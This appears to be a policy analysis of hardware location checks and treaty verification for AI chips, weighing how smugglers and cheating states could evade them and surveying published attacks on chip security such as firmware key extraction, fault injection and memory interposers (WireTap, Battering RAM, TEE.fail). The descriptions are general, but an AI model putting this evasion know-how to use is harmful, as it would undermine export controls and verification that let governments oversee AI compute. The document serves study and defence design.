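Feldgoise, of CSET, says preventing all smuggling would be impossible and that the aim is to detect and disrupt large rings. He expects smugglers to spend money on circumventing or undermining location checks and counts that expense as a benefit, although he thinks nobody can know how much smuggling it would deter. By that standard, a location check can succeed even if some attackers defeat it, as long as it produces leads and makes smuggling more expensive.

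The easiest way to evade the check is to ignore it. A chip without a kill switch keeps computing in China whether or not it responds. The missing reply gives the Bureau of Industry and Security a lead to a front company, but that company may have already served its purpose. Smugglers can set up a shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, according to an estimate by rebuilding.tech.

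A smuggler who wants to keep a front company in business can try to blame a breakdown when a chip stops answering location checks. Chips do break down, and Huizenga's text allows "reasonable time" to repair a failed mechanism. Slowing the replies helps less, because delay can only make a chip look farther away. The smuggler may need neither tactic if the chip's declared location is close to China. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a check that can place a chip only within 1,500 kilometres would accept a chip on either side.

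Otherwise the smuggler must forge quick replies from the licensed site, either by copying the chip's key or by finding a flaw that lets other hardware use the key. This is the only evasion here that requires attacking the chip's security, and a smuggler would try it only if the easier ones stopped working.

How often the checks happen matters too. In the weeks covered by the $510 million allegation, servers were going to China at about $170 million a week. At that rate, a ring could move about $2.2 billion of servers before the first missed reply if checks came every three months, compared with $170 million if they came weekly.

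### The buyer behind the smuggler

The smugglers in the biggest case seem to have had the money and access to attack chips, but no reason to. Epoch AI says resale prices can be one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Even the lower markup on $510 million of servers would bring in about $255 million before expenses, enough to pay for many specialists. If the charges are true, the ring also included a co-founder of the company that made the servers, who could reach them before they left the supply chain.

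The final buyers vary widely. Epoch AI cites press reports of orders for 200 or 300 chips at a time, a single order for 2,000, and a $120 million order on behalf of a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. Few of these buyers would have a laboratory for taking chips apart. But in the Super Micro case, Epoch AI's figures imply that the $510 million corresponds to about 16,000 chips in a few weeks, so one or more buyers in China must have had the money to buy that many chips and the buildings to house them.

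Some users could realistically be states. CSET reported some years ago that the Chinese military was using American-designed AI chips. No state laboratory appears as a customer in the cases above, but nearly all of those cases became public through sellers and middlemen, so a laboratory at the end of the chain could easily go unnoticed. Selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal within China, so such a laboratory would have little to fear from its own police or from foreign inspectors.

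In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware instead of by a key that its owner might extract. A copied key would then be useless by itself. Their method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. It would be harder to tell hundreds of thousands of chips apart, or to resist a laboratory that owned the chip and could try to imitate its fingerprint.

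So it is wrong, or at least unsafe, to assume that export enforcement faces only weak adversaries. Even so, location checks don't necessarily have to withstand a national laboratory, because the buyer who could attack the chip gains little from doing so.

Suppose a laboratory in Shanghai extracts the key from a smuggled H100. If the law doesn't require a kill switch, the chip already works, and the attack makes it no faster or more useful. The smuggler needs the key, which he can load onto a machine in Malaysia so that his front company still looks honest. The buyer benefits only if this lets the smuggler send another shipment. For this to work, the laboratory would have to extract the keys from each batch before the licensed site missed too many checks, then send them back to a smuggler who might be under investigation.

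A state that depended on one supply route might still decide that protecting it was worth a laboratory's time. A front company with a good record is worth far more than its registration fee, since the group in the Thai case failed Nvidia's customer checks and large orders attract attention. Once the laboratory had found a method, the state could spread the cost of that work over many chips.

The buyer's position would change if chips needed a licence to run, because a smuggled chip without one would be useless and every buyer would want the protection broken. The buyer with the best laboratory would be the most likely to break it. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans to introduce a bill next year that would require advanced GPUs to have a licence, checked before they could connect.

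Chinese companies can currently generally rent computing power on chips outside China, which limits what they need to pay for smuggled ones. Faisal reports that the AI Overwatch Act, one of the three measures in the defence package, would target that practice. If the Act succeeds, it too will make smuggled chips more valuable, along with any method of getting round their protections.

### How much protection is enough

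The markups in Epoch AI's table of cases indicate roughly how much smugglers could afford to spend on each chip. One dealer resold 4,800 chips for about $50 million more than the manufacturer's price, or roughly $10,400 a chip. Another made about $53 million on some 2,000 chips, or $26,500 a chip. These figures come from press reports of only two deals and don't subtract expenses, so they are a rough guide. They suggest that spending a few hundred dollars to extract each chip's key would barely reduce smugglers' profits, while spending $30,000 would exceed the markup in both deals unless the buyer agreed to pay more.

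For location checks, the evidence supports tamper resistance that raises the attacker's cost for each chip. Copying a chip's key should take more than software or cheap laboratory equipment, and a method that works on one chip should still require substantial work on the next. A law meant to uncover large smuggling rings doesn't need every chip to withstand a state laboratory, though that would be welcome.

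Chips that require a licence to run, however, would need protection that can withstand the strongest buyer in the market without help from inspectors.

Frequent timed checks would do more than expensive hardening against the methods smugglers have used, but they need to be combined with unannounced visits to the licensed sites. CSET recommends physical inspections as a supplement, especially for following up leads. Inspections should also include some sites whose chips answer every check on time, since a smuggler who had copied a chip's key would miss no checks.

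## The state that cheats on a treaty

A government that wants to open a chip can give the job to a laboratory it already runs, while a smuggler would first have to find someone with the instruments and the skill. There is no AI treaty to study, so the best evidence of what a cheating state could do comes from chipmaking and espionage. China is spending heavily to catch up in chipmaking, and the Soviet Union spent years tampering with American office equipment.

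### Laboratories, chips and obedient companies

Private firms already take advanced chips apart as a business. TechInsights analysed the processor in a new Huawei phone and identified the manufacturing technology used to make it, according to Bloomberg Government's *China's Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds* (2025). Ansari expects state laboratories to go further and reverse-engineer whole chips. Working out how a chip was made is much easier than copying the secret key inside it, but both tasks need many of the same instruments and people. A state can also keep those instruments and people on one problem for years without a paying customer.

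The state has plenty of chips to practise tampering with, and nobody will ask why it owns them. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips supply about a third of China's computing power, which implies a total of around 2 million H100-equivalents. Ruining 1,000 H100s in a laboratory would cost about $30 million and use 0.05% of that total. If the treaty required a count of chips, the state would have to explain the missing ones, but 1,000 failures in so large a stock would hardly stand out.

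Governments can also tell companies what to do. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reports that Chinese chip factories adding capacity must now buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers. A new state-owned company has absorbed engineers from SMEE, a state toolmaker, and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up affiliated with Huawei.

The United States has a more direct way to cheat because Nvidia is an American company. Remote attestation relies on Nvidia's certificates and Nvidia's list of correct hashes. If the US government could secretly compel Nvidia to sign altered firmware and add its hash to the list, American chips would pass every check while running that firmware, without anyone having to open a chip package. Cankaya thinks rival states are unlikely to trust commercial suppliers to resist pressure from their own governments.

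### How far China's chip industry has come

A state with its own chip factories can make AI chips that no foreign supplier has recorded. It can also copy the inspectors' equipment. The United States can rely on allied suppliers for its best chips, but China increasingly has to make its own.

SMIC, China's largest chip foundry, made the Huawei phone processor, which TechInsights called the country's most advanced domestic manufacturing to date, but it used ASML's lithography machines. Tom's Hardware reports that China has begun to build its own "immersion" machines, with about five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. These machines print circuits by shining light through a thin layer of liquid. ASML installs roughly 130 in a typical year. The Chinese machine that SMIC has been testing resembles an ASML model from 2008.

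Printing the finest circuits requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. China has a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen that had not printed a chip by August. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but people who spoke to Reuters thought 2030 was more realistic. In October a Shanghai start-up showed a light source for such machines. In *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, Li (2026) puts the light source three to five years from mass production. It produces 15 watts, compared with roughly 600 watts for the sources ASML sells.

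China may be less self-sufficient in lithography than some claims suggest. SMEE says that Chinese suppliers provide more than 90% of the key components in its new lithography machines, according to *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (DIGITIMES, 2026). But *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that many critical parts of the new immersion machines come from Japan, and that the leading machine in Huawei's programme uses Zeiss lenses that are sold only to ASML.

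The shortfall is even larger in AI chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it is short of fast memory, and to stay three to four years behind in chip performance through 2030. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

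A country that far behind would struggle to win an open race, but it might still have enough chips to cheat. If Nvidia produced the equivalent of 5 million H100s in a year (an invented round number), 1% of that would be 50,000. Baker and colleagues design their verification scheme for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so a small domestic industry could supply enough chips for a serious violation.

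The lag matters even less if the state wants to counterfeit the inspectors' equipment. Cankaya wants to monitor data centres with network taps, which copy and hash the traffic entering and leaving the servers. The taps would use ordinary parts and as little logic as possible, which makes them hard to hack but presumably easy to copy. Factories well behind the leading edge could make their chips.

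China may also have caught up in chipmaking by the time hardened AI chips are common. Ansari cites an estimate that the full set of on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work began now, the mechanisms would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, after even the later date for Chinese EUV chips. Such forecasts often slip, but a treaty that depended on foreign control of China's chip supply could lose that control just as its hardware was ready.

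### The typewriters in Moscow

*Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), a history published by the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes in detail how one state patiently tampered with another's equipment. Soviet intelligence hid listening devices in 16 IBM electric typewriters, 13 at the American embassy in Moscow and three at the consulate in Leningrad. The first arrived in October 1976, and the Americans found none of them until July 1984.

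Each device was hidden inside a metal bar that looked solid. The device sensed the magnetic disturbances from the typewriter's moving parts, used them to identify each character typed, and sent the text to a nearby listening post in short radio bursts. The designers clearly knew how American inspectors worked. They hid the bursts among the signals of Soviet television stations, filtered out the frequencies that one kind of detector was designed to pick up, and could switch the devices off remotely when an inspection team was in the area.

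Over those years the Soviets produced five versions of the bug. NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician could install one in half an hour. Maneki thinks the Soviets most likely installed the bugs while their customs officials had the typewriters, before the diplomats received them.

The Americans missed a chance to find the implants in 1978, when inspectors discovered an unexplained antenna in the embassy chimney. A technician examined the typewriters but x-rayed only the motor and power supply parts, which looked normal because the implants of that time ran on batteries. Later versions drew mains power through a modified switch, so the Soviets no longer had to replace batteries. In 1983 a friendly government warned that it had found a Soviet device in its own embassy, and the next year the NSA shipped about 11 tons of equipment home from Moscow. A technician there noticed an extra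 coil on one typewriter's modified power switch and x-rayed the whole machine, which revealed the implant.

Inspectors under an AI treaty would face some of the same difficulties as the embassy. Their monitoring devices would pass through the inspected state's customs and then stay for years in buildings on its territory. Visits to the embassy had not revealed the implants, which a laboratory at home found by comparing x-rays of each machine with x-rays of normal ones.

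Still, the Soviets had an easier task than a treaty cheat would. Sixteen typewriters were enough to produce a stream of documents, and mistakes did little harm: the devices could not register a space or a hyphen, but the Soviets could guess what was missing. A state that forged reports from monitoring equipment could not leave gaps, because the inspecting side would check the reports. We also cannot tell from one case how long such operations usually last, since undiscovered ones are missing from the record.

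### Is Cankaya's worst case too pessimistic?

In Cankaya's worst case, the inspected government and all its companies act together, with all of these resources and cyber capabilities as good as any in the world. The inspecting side is just as strong and wants to steal the inspected state's models and code. Each side distrusts every chip made abroad, even after inspecting it, and all foreign software that it can't verify mathematically. The hardest violation to catch is secretly running an approved model for a forbidden purpose. Cankaya calls this account of the threat under-developed and asks security experts to criticise it.

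It is reasonable to assume that the parties are two top cyber powers, because an agreement to restrain advanced AI would have little effect without the United States and China. That assumption would be excessive for a member with a few data centres full of imported chips. The distrust of foreign chips also seems justified. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

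It makes sense to design the equipment as though every domestic company would help the state cheat, because an inspector can't tell from outside which companies are honest. As a prediction, though, that assumption is too pessimistic. Chinese chip companies don't act as one even with heavy state support. In March the heads of several called their own toolmaking industry "small, fragmented, and weak", Tom's Hardware reports. A government could also cheat with one company's data centre and tell the others nothing. Even if every company did join in, some employees might reveal the secret, so a treaty that gave up on whistleblowers would lose a useful check.

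In another respect, Cankaya may be too optimistic in assuming that even the worst-case state wants to hide its cheating. A state will want to hide it only while it values its place in the treaty.

### What holds a cheating state back

A state that wants to carry out a large forbidden training run must defeat the tamper resistance of thousands of chips, but running an approved model for a covert influence campaign might take only a few servers. The need for scale therefore protects rules on training much better than rules on use. Cankaya leaves open how much hidden activity like the influence campaign would matter.

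Large programmes also involve many people, and Baker and colleagues propose using whistleblower schemes, staff interviews and national intelligence to find those willing to talk. If each person who knows about the cheating has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so that year is 26% with 30 people and 95% with 300.

The 1% figure is invented, and a security service would keep the real one low by choosing its people carefully and watching them. Maneki writes that manufacturing the device in the friendly government's embassy required a large modern industry employing many people. Yet the warning came from the discovery of the device, and she mentions no Soviet informant. China has been less successful at keeping its EUV programme secret. The programme involves more than 3,000 researchers and a high-security laboratory, but Reuters described the prototype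 in December 2025, less than a year after its completion. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of all three checks unclear, which fits this mixed record.

Getting caught hurts a state more if it depends on the countries it has deceived. All of China's advanced chips are made with ASML machines, which need servicing. The MATCH Act, which members of Congress introduced in April, would ban servicing them at China's main chipmakers and give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to do the same. Losing that servicing would be a severe penalty for breaking a treaty. But if the United States has already imposed the ban as an ordinary export control, China can't lose the same access again by cheating.

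A state that plans to cheat can't be sure its tampering will go unnoticed, because it can rehearse only against equipment it has copied and inspection methods it knows about. The Soviets who bugged typewriters in the American embassy had prepared for the detectors Americans brought there, but not for the Americans taking the typewriters to a laboratory. In Cankaya's scheme, the monitors send out hashes continuously, so inspectors would notice if they stopped. The state would have to make the monitors send convincing false hashes while defeating every other safeguard at the same time. It would also have to store the data behind the hashes, and inspectors could later test samples of that data with better software.

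A small daily risk of detection adds up over a long violation. If an attack has a 99% chance of escaping notice each day, the chance that it stays hidden through a 180-day training run is only 16%. At 99.9% the chance rises to 84%, which is why rehearsal is so valuable to the state. This calculation assumes that each day's risk is independent, so it probably overstates the state's chance of being caught, since an attack that has worked for a week may keep working for the same reasons.

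### Obstruction and open withdrawal

A government that fears an inspection can hinder it without leaving the treaty. While the NSA was replacing the embassy's equipment in 1984, the Soviets cut power to the elevator for "preventive maintenance", and staff had to carry most of the machines by hand. Maneki also records that the Soviets had a history of poisoning or otherwise injuring foreign technicians who investigated listening devices. A government could find many similar excuses at an AI data centre, such as a cooling failure or a safety alarm on the day inspectors arrive.

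Baker and colleagues point out that the parties to a treaty can treat refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself and presume the refusing state is hiding something worse, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. The parties would also need deadlines for restoring access when obstruction might be accidental. Cankaya wants them to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends in a finding of either technical error or malice.

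Once a state announces that it is leaving the treaty, it no longer needs loyal accomplices or an attack that works the first time. Cankaya notes that an open attacker can try any method as often as it likes. Suppose the chips need a licence to run, and the only known way to bypass it ruins nine chips in ten. A state cheating in secret would struggle to explain the ruined chips, but one that had openly left with 100,000 chips would still get 10,000 working ones.

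Verification still gives the other members some warning. Suppose a forbidden training run takes six months. If the state withdraws from the treaty before it starts, the other members have six months to respond. If it trains in secret for four months and withdraws when inspectors get close, they have only two months. A state that means to break the rules may therefore do best to cheat for as long as it can and then leave.

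If cheating and withdrawal bring the same sanctions, a state that is prepared to withdraw risks nothing extra by cheating first. The penalty for being caught cheating therefore has to be heavier than the penalty for leaving openly, and the other members have to be able to impose the extra penalty on a state that has already left.

A state's options after withdrawing from the treaty depend on its supply of chips. China would have to rely mostly on its existing stock, since Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it used only Chinese-made memory. The United States would lose much less by withdrawing, as long as Taiwan kept making its chips and ASML kept supplying the chipmaking machines. China would therefore have more reason to ask for hardware that can stop American chips from working if the United States withdrew, but the people who designed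 those chips could help the United States get round the restriction.

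## Physical attacks on chips: equipment, cost and published results

Attacks on a chip's security range from running a program on the server to rewiring the silicon. The cheapest attacks exploit flaws in firmware. Others measure the chip's power use or emissions, disturb the chip until it makes an error the attacker can use, or put a device on the wires to its memory. The most demanding are invasive attacks, in which the attacker opens the chip's package. A state can afford all of these. If a smuggler can also carry out several of them, the two adversaries differ less in capability than one would expect from their budgets.

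Most published results come from universities, which have more skill than a typical smuggler and far less money than a state. These results show what a small, capable group can do, but state laboratories may be able to do much more.

### Firmware flaws

An attacker with a firmware exploit may need no equipment beyond the server itself. Finding the flaw is the hard part and can require reverse-engineering a lot of undocumented code, but anyone who obtains a finished exploit can skip that work.

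Each of AMD's EPYC Milan server processors, for example, has a secret called the root seed, from which it derives the key that signs its attestation reports. AMD wanted to stop a processor with old, flawed firmware from posing as an updated one, so it gave each firmware version its own secret. In simplified form, the processor hashes the root seed 255 − v times to get the secret for version v, so it hashes the seed 245 times for version 10 and 244 times for version 11. Hashing version 11's secret once more gives version 10's, but nobody can run the hash backwards, so old firmware can't work out the secret of newer firmware. Someone who has the root seed can calculate the secret for every version.

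Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root seed with software alone. They started from a flaw that AMD had acknowledged in 2021, which is permanent because it is in the read-only boot program. AMD's update let customers tell patched machines from unpatched ones, but an owner can reinstall the old firmware. Shen and Qin used the flaw to run their own code on the security processor. AMD had stopped firmware from reading the fuses that hold the seed but had not properly stopped it from writing to them, which allowed Shen and Qin to recover the seed. With it, they could forge a valid report for any firmware version.

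AMD replied that no action seemed necessary, because the attack depended on a flaw it had already disclosed. Shen and Qin have published their code. Using it requires full control of the server's software and of the memory chip that stores its firmware, which any owner has. An attacker must repeat the extraction on each processor, since each has its own seed, but every processor of the same model has the flaw.

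Nvidia's chips are harder to judge. Gu and colleagues describe Nvidia's confidential-computing system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect, which hinders independent reviewers as well as attackers. Nvidia's own security team has found serious flaws in the firmware of the small management computer on server boards. One flaw allowed an attacker to run code without logging in, and the team also switched off the server's Secure Boot. These flaws affect the server around the GPU, not the GPU's own root of trust. The H100 has counters that track its arithmetic operations, but Ansari considers them the weakest basis for policing a hostile owner, because firmware can access them and Nvidia designed them for debugging.

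A smuggler can use a firmware exploit once someone publishes or sells it, while a state can look for flaws itself and keep any it finds secret. The manufacturer may then never learn about them.

### Eavesdropping on power and emissions

A chip's power use and radio emissions vary slightly with the data it is processing. An attacker who records these variations while the chip signs messages may be able to work out the signing key statistically. The usual equipment is a probe, an oscilloscope and a computer, and the attacker needs to understand signal processing and cryptography. The attack yields one chip's key, and because the package can stay closed, the chip may go on working and look untouched.

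Shen and Qin cite attacks in which software extracted secrets using a processor's own performance counters and power readings, so the attacker didn't need a probe.

In *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, Bellemare (2024) notes that Intel's SGX, a protected execution area in many of its server processors, does not defend its attestation key against power analysis. Bellemare thinks it reasonable to assume that someone with physical access could extract the key. O'Gara and colleagues add that newer machine-learning methods defeat some established defences.

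Most research on protecting chips from physical attack concerns smart cards and other small, low-power devices. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, which could mask the faint signal from its security processor. This masking probably helps less against an owner, who can request signatures while the rest of the chip is idle. A smuggling ring would have to hire a specialist for this work, while a state could assign a team to one chip model for years.

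### Deliberate faults

An attacker can make a chip malfunction by briefly changing its supply voltage or clock signal, or by firing a laser at it. If the fault occurs just as the chip checks a firmware signature, the chip may accept firmware it should reject. The equipment for voltage attacks can be fairly simple, but laser attacks require a better laboratory and access to the bare silicon.

Shen and Qin describe how Robert Buhren and colleagues used voltage faults in 2021 to bypass the signature check in AMD's boot program. The team could then load its own firmware and extract attestation secrets from three generations of processors. The attack required opening the server's case but not the chip. Voltage faults have also worked on an Nvidia Tegra processor, which is made for embedded devices and is not a data-centre GPU. The faults reactivated a hidden loader meant only for factory testing,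 which gave the attackers the decryption keys for later stages of start-up.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) points out that faults against a single security mechanism are usually unreliable. This is less of an obstacle to an owner with private access, who can often restart the chip and try again.

Some faults can be caused without equipment. Repeatedly reading the same row of memory cells can make neighbouring cells leak charge until their bits flip, an effect called Rowhammer. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) caused between about 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four models of Nvidia workstation GPU. Nvidia recommends error correction as a defence. On these GPUs, it is thought to repair one flipped bit in every 16 bytes and detect two. With error correction switched on, an A6000 still had an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each error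 made the GPU unusable until someone reset it. Lin and colleagues also used such errors to take control of the host computer. Preparation took four days, and gaining access to the computer's memory then took less than two minutes.

A smuggler or state that already owns the host computer gains little from an attack that gives control of it. Lin and colleagues also found that the attack failed on every GPU they tested that had high-bandwidth memory, the stacked kind used in data-centre chips such as the H100. They think the error correction in newer memory could still fail when several bits flip together, but they leave that for future work.

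A GPU also flags itself as defective and qualifies for return to the manufacturer after nine uncorrectable errors in one memory bank. Lin and colleagues could bring their A6000 to this state within 18 hours using only software. If the same were possible on data-centre chips, an owner could create a genuine fault record for a chip he planned to report as scrapped.

### The 2025 attacks on memory connections

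Intel and AMD server processors can run a program in a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a protected area that even the server's operator is not supposed to be able to read. SGX and TDX are Intel's versions, and SEV-SNP is AMD's. Much of the program's data is stored outside the processor, in memory modules that plug into slots on the circuit board, so the processor encrypts it first.

In 2025 two academic teams defeated this protection with *interposers*, small circuit boards that sit between a memory module and its slot. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap, described in SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarises how the team then extended the attack to newer memory. Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham built Battering RAM.

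| Attack | Memory type | Equipment | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Second-hand electronics | Intel SGX: the team extracted a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | A module costing under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP: the team gained access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX: the team extracted the attestation key. AMD SEV-SNP: it extracted signing keys from a protected program |

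All three attacks exploit how the processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address produces the same encrypted text until the encryption key changes (*TEE Anchor*, 2026). Someone watching the connection to memory can't read a value but can recognise it when it appears again. When the processor computes a signature, the secret key determines which stored values it fetches, so an observer who recognises those values can work out the key. Chuang and colleagues recovered a key this way from a single signature. Battering RAM instead makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so the attacker can reach protected data through an unprotected address.

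Intel's consumer processors once had stronger memory encryption, in which the encrypted text changed with every write. It covered at most 512 megabytes, whereas the weaker encryption in Intel's server processors covers up to a terabyte. Intel has said it can't fix current processors with an update, and *TEE Anchor* calls waiting for robust hardware fixes "not realistic as of 2026".

The low cost of these attacks surprised even people who knew the field. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* had already shown a similar way to spy on SGX in 2020, but Chuang and colleagues say earlier work put the equipment at around $170,000, which they consider a vast overestimate. They used tweezers, simple soldering irons and outdated, second-hand signal recorders. They put the cost of this equipment at under $1,000, which doesn't include their time, and that must have cost far more.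 *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) relays a report that the finished attack takes three minutes. The attack also requires control of the server's operating system, which the owner already has.

The manufacturers did not dispute the results. Intel said in a security announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), that the new work does not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD takes the same view, and SecurityWeek reported that neither company seemed concerned about Battering RAM because it needs physical access. They had released software fixes for the Leuven team's earlier BadRAM attack, which needed only $10 of equipment, but Battering RAM bypasses those fixes.

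Like Nvidia's decision to exclude attacks that open the package, this position suits cloud customers but does not help when the owner is the attacker. Some AI verification schemes make the same exclusion. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for proving facts about AI models that run on H100s, treats memory interposers and physically swapped GPUs as out of scope.

Chuang and colleagues report that many TEE users have since begun checking that their hardware is in a secure data centre, or accepting only particular processors known to be in one. An export-control agency can't use the first solution as easily, because it is trying to establish where the chip is.

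### What the memory attacks mean for AI chips

These attacks targeted Intel and AMD processors, which AI servers use alongside GPUs and which Nvidia's confidential mode relies on. Chuang and colleagues forged an Intel report, which let them present an attestation from an Nvidia GPU in a different computer as if it came from their own machine. They passed Nvidia's check while running AI work with no protection.

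The attack did not extract the secret key fused into an Nvidia GPU, so it would not defeat a location check that times the GPU's own signature. A server in Malaysia could forward the check's request to a smuggled GPU in Shenzhen, but the added delay would be evidence that the GPU was not in Malaysia. The attack would defeat a location check that relied on the Intel processor's key.

Treaty verification is more exposed because some of the record of which code and data produced a model would probably come from the main processor, which loads the program and feeds data to the GPU. A state that had extracted the processor's key could sign false statements for that part of the record.

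Evidence of the attack may also be hard to find. KU Leuven says that Battering RAM can work without leaving any trace. A TEE.fail attacker needs the interposer only until he has the key, and can then remove it and keep forging reports for as long as others accept that key. An inspector who arrived later might find an ordinary server, and a seal on the chip package would be intact because nobody had touched the package.

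### Opening the package

An invasive attacker removes the chip's packaging to reach the circuit. The attacker may then photograph it with an electron microscope, place fine needles on its wires to read signals, or rewire it with a focused ion beam. These methods can extract a secret key or alter the chip, but they require expensive instruments and skilled operators, and they can easily ruin the chip.

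Keys stored in fuses are a natural target because programming a fuse changes it physically, and Bellemare reports that fuses are prone to imaging attacks. Instead of storing a key, some newer chips generate it from tiny manufacturing differences between supposedly identical components. Bellemare cites a case in which an electron microscope revealed even this kind of key with very high accuracy. The chip's design used high voltage to permanently break down one transistor in each pair, and the microscope could show which one.

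In 2010 the engineer Christopher Tarnovsky described how he had read secrets from an Infineon security chip of the kind that protects keys in ordinary computers. It took him about six months to get a probe onto the chip's internal wiring. The chip was far simpler than an H100, but it was designed to resist attack, and one person defeated it. Bellemare wants researchers to establish what physical attacks cost, so that designers can take it into account.

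An attack that destroys the chip is of limited use to a smuggler, who needs a working chip as well as a copy of its key. But every chip of a model has the same read-only boot program, so an attacker who recovers it from a destroyed chip and finds a flaw may be able to attack the others with software.

A rich smuggling ring might buy some of this work from a commercial laboratory, though a reputable one would presumably refuse to extract a key. Petrie treats a clandestine non-state project with $1 billion as the main threat to his proposed off-switch for AI chips, and considers a state openly attacking its own chips harder to defend against. A state could mount either kind of attack, but few smugglers have anything close to $1 billion.

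### Small features, many layers and stacked memory

Only a tiny fraction of an H100's 80 billion transistors handle security. O'Gara and colleagues expect smaller features, extra layers of metal wiring and more complex packaging to make those transistors harder for attackers to find and reach. Petrie adds that chips made with processes finer than 7 nanometres, which include leading AI chips, have features too small for most common ion-beam tools to resolve, and that an imprecise cut could ruin the chip.

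These obstacles are real but easy to overstate. The upper layers of wiring are much coarser than the transistors beneath them, and a state may own better instruments than the common ones. All chips of the same model share a layout, so the attacker needs to locate a target only once per model.

O'Gara and colleagues warn that a chip's complexity also causes trouble for defenders, because it makes hidden malicious circuits harder to find. An inspector who suspects that a state has rerouted a few wires must search the same 80 billion transistors as the attacker. The established way to image a whole chip is to strip off its layers one at a time, which destroys it. Bellemare describes X-ray methods that may eventually show all the wiring without damaging the chip, but they are still at an early stage.

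Stacked memory helps the defender more clearly. An H100's fast memory is inside the same package as the processor, so there is no slot for an interposer. An attacker could still open the package, but he would need invasive methods instead of a €50 module. Red Hot Cyber's *With 50 dollars and physical access to the server* therefore overstates the protection when it describes this sort of integrated memory as making physical access to the connection impossible. The protection also doesn't extend to the rest of the server, which may still use ordinary memory modules, the route used in the TEE.fail attack.

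Faster memory connections have proved a weaker defence. According to SecurityWeek, WireTap's researchers suggested them as one way to hinder the attack, but within weeks the same researchers published TEE.fail, which works on the faster DDR5 standard.

### What a smuggler could afford

The cheap attacks are well within a smuggler's budget. A TEE.fail set-up costs less than a tenth of the roughly $10,400 markup that one dealer made on each smuggled chip, and the attacker can reuse it on the next server. Skill is a bigger obstacle than money, but publishing an attack reduces the skill others need. The Leuven team has released the design files and code for its interposer, and Shen and Qin have done the same for their firmware exploit. A smuggling ring that could not have invented these attacks might be able to hire an electronics technician to repeat them.

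Smugglers could therefore attack the hardware of server processors now in use, though they are usually expected to forge paperwork and leave such attacks to states. The cheapest attacks might also suit a state that is cheating on a treaty. If a €50 circuit board can defeat the protection, the state's expensive laboratory may add little. A state under inspection also wants an attack that is reliable and leaves no marks, and a memory interposer, which can be removed afterwards, meets that need better than an ion beam.

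However, the manufacturers did not design these processors to withstand an owner with an interposer. The results show how cheaply someone can defeat protection designed for a different attacker, and a chip designed to resist its owner could cost far more to break. Fewer smugglers could then pay for the attack, which would widen the gap between smugglers and states again.

The key inside the GPU matters most for location checks, and none of the published attacks described here extracts it from an H100 or a newer Nvidia data-centre chip. This is only weak evidence that the key is hard to extract, because researchers have had much less time to study Nvidia's protections, which first appeared in the H100, than Intel's and AMD's. A smuggler who needed the key today would probably have to pay for original research. A state could easily afford that research, and could also attempt precise circuit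 edits that almost no one else can make.

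## The cost of one successful attack and the cost of thousands

A state could afford to work out how to extract an H100's key, but the price of the first success says little about the price of defeating every chip in a data centre. That depends on how much of the work the attacker must repeat for each further chip:

total cost = F + n × c

F is the fixed cost of finding a method that works, including researchers' time, instruments and the chips they ruin while learning. The cost of applying the method to each chip, c, covers labour, machine time and breakages. The number of chips is n.

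The table uses invented figures. One attack has a fixed cost of $5 million plus $2,000 a chip. The other, an invasive attack, costs $50,000 a chip and occupies one machine for a week per chip. The table leaves out its fixed cost. A tool-year is one machine running for a year.

| Chips | Cheap to repeat: total | Cheap to repeat: per chip | Invasive: total | Invasive: tool-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
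| 500 | $6 million | $12,000 | $25 million | 10 |
| 5,000 | $15 million | $3,000 | $250 million | 96 |
| 100,000 | $205 million | $2,050 | $5 billion | about 1,900 |

The attack that is cheap to repeat costs a smuggler with 500 chips almost six times as much per chip as it costs a state with 100,000, because the smuggler spreads the $5 million fixed cost over fewer chips. The invasive attack is no cheaper per chip for an attacker who has more chips.

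Smart-card evaluators already score the first successful attack separately from its repetition. In *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), guidance from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, "identification" means developing and demonstrating an attack, and "exploitation" means repeating it on another card by following a script. Evaluators add the points for both but never multiply by the number of cards, so a good score doesn't show what it would cost to defeat a large stock. *The Role of Cost in the Integration of Security Features* (2021) suggests calling a chip extremely secure if the only successful attack costs hundreds of millions of euros. If $300 million of that were fixed cost, it would come to $3,000 per chip for a state with 100,000 chips, a tenth of the price of an H100.

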